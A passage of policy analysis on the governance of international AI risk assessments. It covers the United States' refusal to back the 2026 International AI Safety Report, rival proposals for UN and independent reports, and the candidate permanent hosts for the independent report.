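The 2026 edition lists nominees from 29 countries, the EU, the OECD and the UN on its Expert Advisory Panel. The United States still had a nominee in July 2025 but is not on this list. When the edition came out, Bengio confirmed that the United States had declined to support it. He said the country had given feedback on earlier versions but would not sign the final one. The Commerce Department did not respond to a request for comment, and the government's reasons remain unclear.

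US officials may have objected to something in the text, though if so, they apparently did not ask for a printed dissent like Ireland's in 2024. Or they may have been withdrawing from international commitments in general. The United States left the World Health Organization and the Paris Agreement in January 2026, and in February it voted against the appointment of the UN panel's members.

Having governments endorse the report's scope would probably not have kept the United States in the project, whether it objected to a finding or to the subject. Endorsement could not have satisfied an official who disliked a finding. It might have helped if the dispute was about the subject, because a government that has publicly accepted a question finds it harder to disown the answer. But officials who did not want an international report on frontier risks could also have refused to endorse its questions.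 The other 29 countries would then have had to choose between delaying the report and continuing without the United States, which they eventually did.

The United States stayed away from the IPCC's February 2025 meeting in Hangzhou, where it could have blocked the outlines of the next climate reports. A right to endorse the scope of an AI report would give it far less power and would hardly have persuaded it to take part.

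The American decision affected the report's standing more than its content. Researchers at Stanford, Princeton and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology helped write it, and the largest American developers reviewed it.

The United States has taken its own steps on AI risk. Tanner and colleagues write that in June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that set up a voluntary scheme for developers to give the government up to 30 days' access to certain advanced models before release. The federal centre that evaluates AI models has agreements with five leading developers. A government with that much access has less need for an international synthesis. Countries without such a centre depend far more on an international synthesis, and their officials may wonder why the country with most of the leading companies would not support it.

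### What became of the two-report plan

Pouget and colleagues proposed pairing the academics' annual report with a broad UN report that governments and scientists would produce together over several years. The UN report would be slow, but working on it would build relationships between officials and scientists.

They also suggested that the UN could formally request the annual report as an input, and that the two bodies could exchange observers and share some experts. They advised against closer ties because pressure to harmonise the findings could compromise the independent report. And if the UN report relied on it alone, some member states might feel excluded and reject the result.

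Morse and colleagues instead wanted a single annual UN report, with their council of 40 states voting on its text and its experts. They argued that support from member states would get a report more publicity and more influence on policy. They cited as precedents the governing bodies of the International Civil Aviation Organization and the International Atomic Energy Agency, where governments oversee technical experts.

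Those precedents are weaker than they look. The atomic agency's board, for example, approves safety standards, and a vote is a sensible way to settle a standard but a poor way to settle whether an AI model can help someone build a weapon. The plan did have one good safeguard, which was that the working groups would publish their own reports as preliminary drafts, so readers could have compared them with what the council later approved.

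The UN adopted neither plan. The table compares what Pouget and colleagues proposed with what exists.

| Feature | UN report, as proposed | UN Scientific Panel | Independent report, as proposed | International AI Safety Report, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency | Every few years | Yearly, plus thematic briefs | At least yearly | Yearly so far |
| Subject | Broad range of risks and benefits | Broad, but non-military | Risks of advanced AI | Emerging risks of general-purpose AI |
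| Final say over the text | Scientists and governments together | Panel members | Independent academics | Chair |
| Governments' role in scope | Member states agree on it | They set the mandate and comment at hearings | Limited, for example endorsement | Their nominees advise the chair |
| Home | UN | UN | A permanent international host | UK government and Mila, for now |

Pouget and colleagues had warned against the kind of panel the UN eventually built. They thought a purely scientist-led UN process could dilute the content on AI risks and still lack the legitimacy that comes from involving member states. The content has not been diluted so far, since the panel's July report raises the possibility of catastrophic outcomes and its first brief dealt with loss of control. The concern about legitimacy is harder to dismiss, because the panel's findings do not commit any government to anything,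 even to agreeing that they are correct.

A division by subject is all that remains of the plan. Bengio and colleagues narrowed the 2026 edition partly to complement the panel. Even so, participants in the July discussion noticed that both assessments cover job losses, biological risks, personal autonomy, deepfakes and cyberattacks. Some duplication is useful because two groups that reach the same conclusion should be more convincing than one. But Bengio chairs one project and co-chairs the other, so agreement between them is weaker confirmation than it appears.

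In *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few*, Finlay (2026) argues that efforts such as a forthcoming Global South report on AI safety and the Singapore Consensus on research priorities have largely proceeded separately. She co-led a session in Geneva and hoped the Dialogue would connect these efforts.

Nobody is producing the slow report that governments and scientists would write together. The Dialogue is the nearest substitute, but it lasts two days and ends with a summary by its co-chairs. A jointly approved text would be most valuable if governments were negotiating binding limits on AI, because they would then need facts that none of them could dispute. Until then, its absence probably does little harm, and the IPCC's deadlock suggests that such a text would be very hard to finish.

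### Who could host the independent report

The International AI Safety Report still has no permanent host. In 2024, Pouget and colleagues compared three possible hosts on four criteria. Competence covers money, expertise and connections. Independence means that no government or company can capture the host, and robustness means that political and commercial disputes don't distort its work. Inclusiveness means that a broad range of countries takes part. The table gives their ratings, which they called initial indications, with a revised judgement where later events justify one.

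| Host | Competence | Independence | Robustness | Inclusiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network of AI safety institutes | Uncertain, now fairly strong | Mixed | Strong, now mixed | Weak |
| OECD | Strong | Mixed | Mixed, now fairly weak | Mixed |
| International Science Council | Uncertain | Strong | Mixed | Strong |

The institutes have gained experience since 2024. The British one has supported two full editions, and its American counterpart has agreements with developers. The network now looks less robust. Pouget and colleagues thought serious disagreements unlikely in a small, technical group of friendly countries, but the American government has since declined to support the report that the network would host. The network has also dropped "safety" from its name and is now, according to Finlay, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

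The OECD has long produced technical reports every year, and it contributed scenarios to the 2026 edition. But its 38 member governments, including the United States, generally decide by consensus, so any one of them could stop it from taking on the report. China is not a member and is building its own institution, the World AI Cooperation Organization. Tanner and colleagues write that 29 countries have signed the agreement to establish it, although participants in the July discussion saw it as mostly for show. An OECD report might now look more like the product of one bloc than it would have in 2024.

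The International Science Council brings together scientific organisations, so a government's withdrawal would hurt it less. Its weaknesses are that it often raises money project by project and has limited experience with AI companies.

One of its committees, on Antarctic research, also illustrates the risk of working at a distance from governments. Pouget and colleagues describe the committee's climate findings as robust but say governments have often been slow to turn them into binding policy. Talks on protected areas in the Southern Ocean have continued since 2002, but those talks require consensus among governments, so the delay may have little to do with who wrote the science.

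The UN panel has changed what the independent report needs from a host. In 2024, the report had to be inclusive because no worldwide body was assessing AI. Now that every UN member can question a scientific panel in the General Assembly, the independent report can give more weight to technical skill and to withstanding political disputes. The International Science Council could formally host it, with staff on loan from several safety institutes and money from several governments and foundations. The UK could then lend its experts without also choosing the chair. Pouget and colleagues advised continuing the UK-led process until a successor was ready. That is still sensible, but the temporary arrangement is now about three years old.
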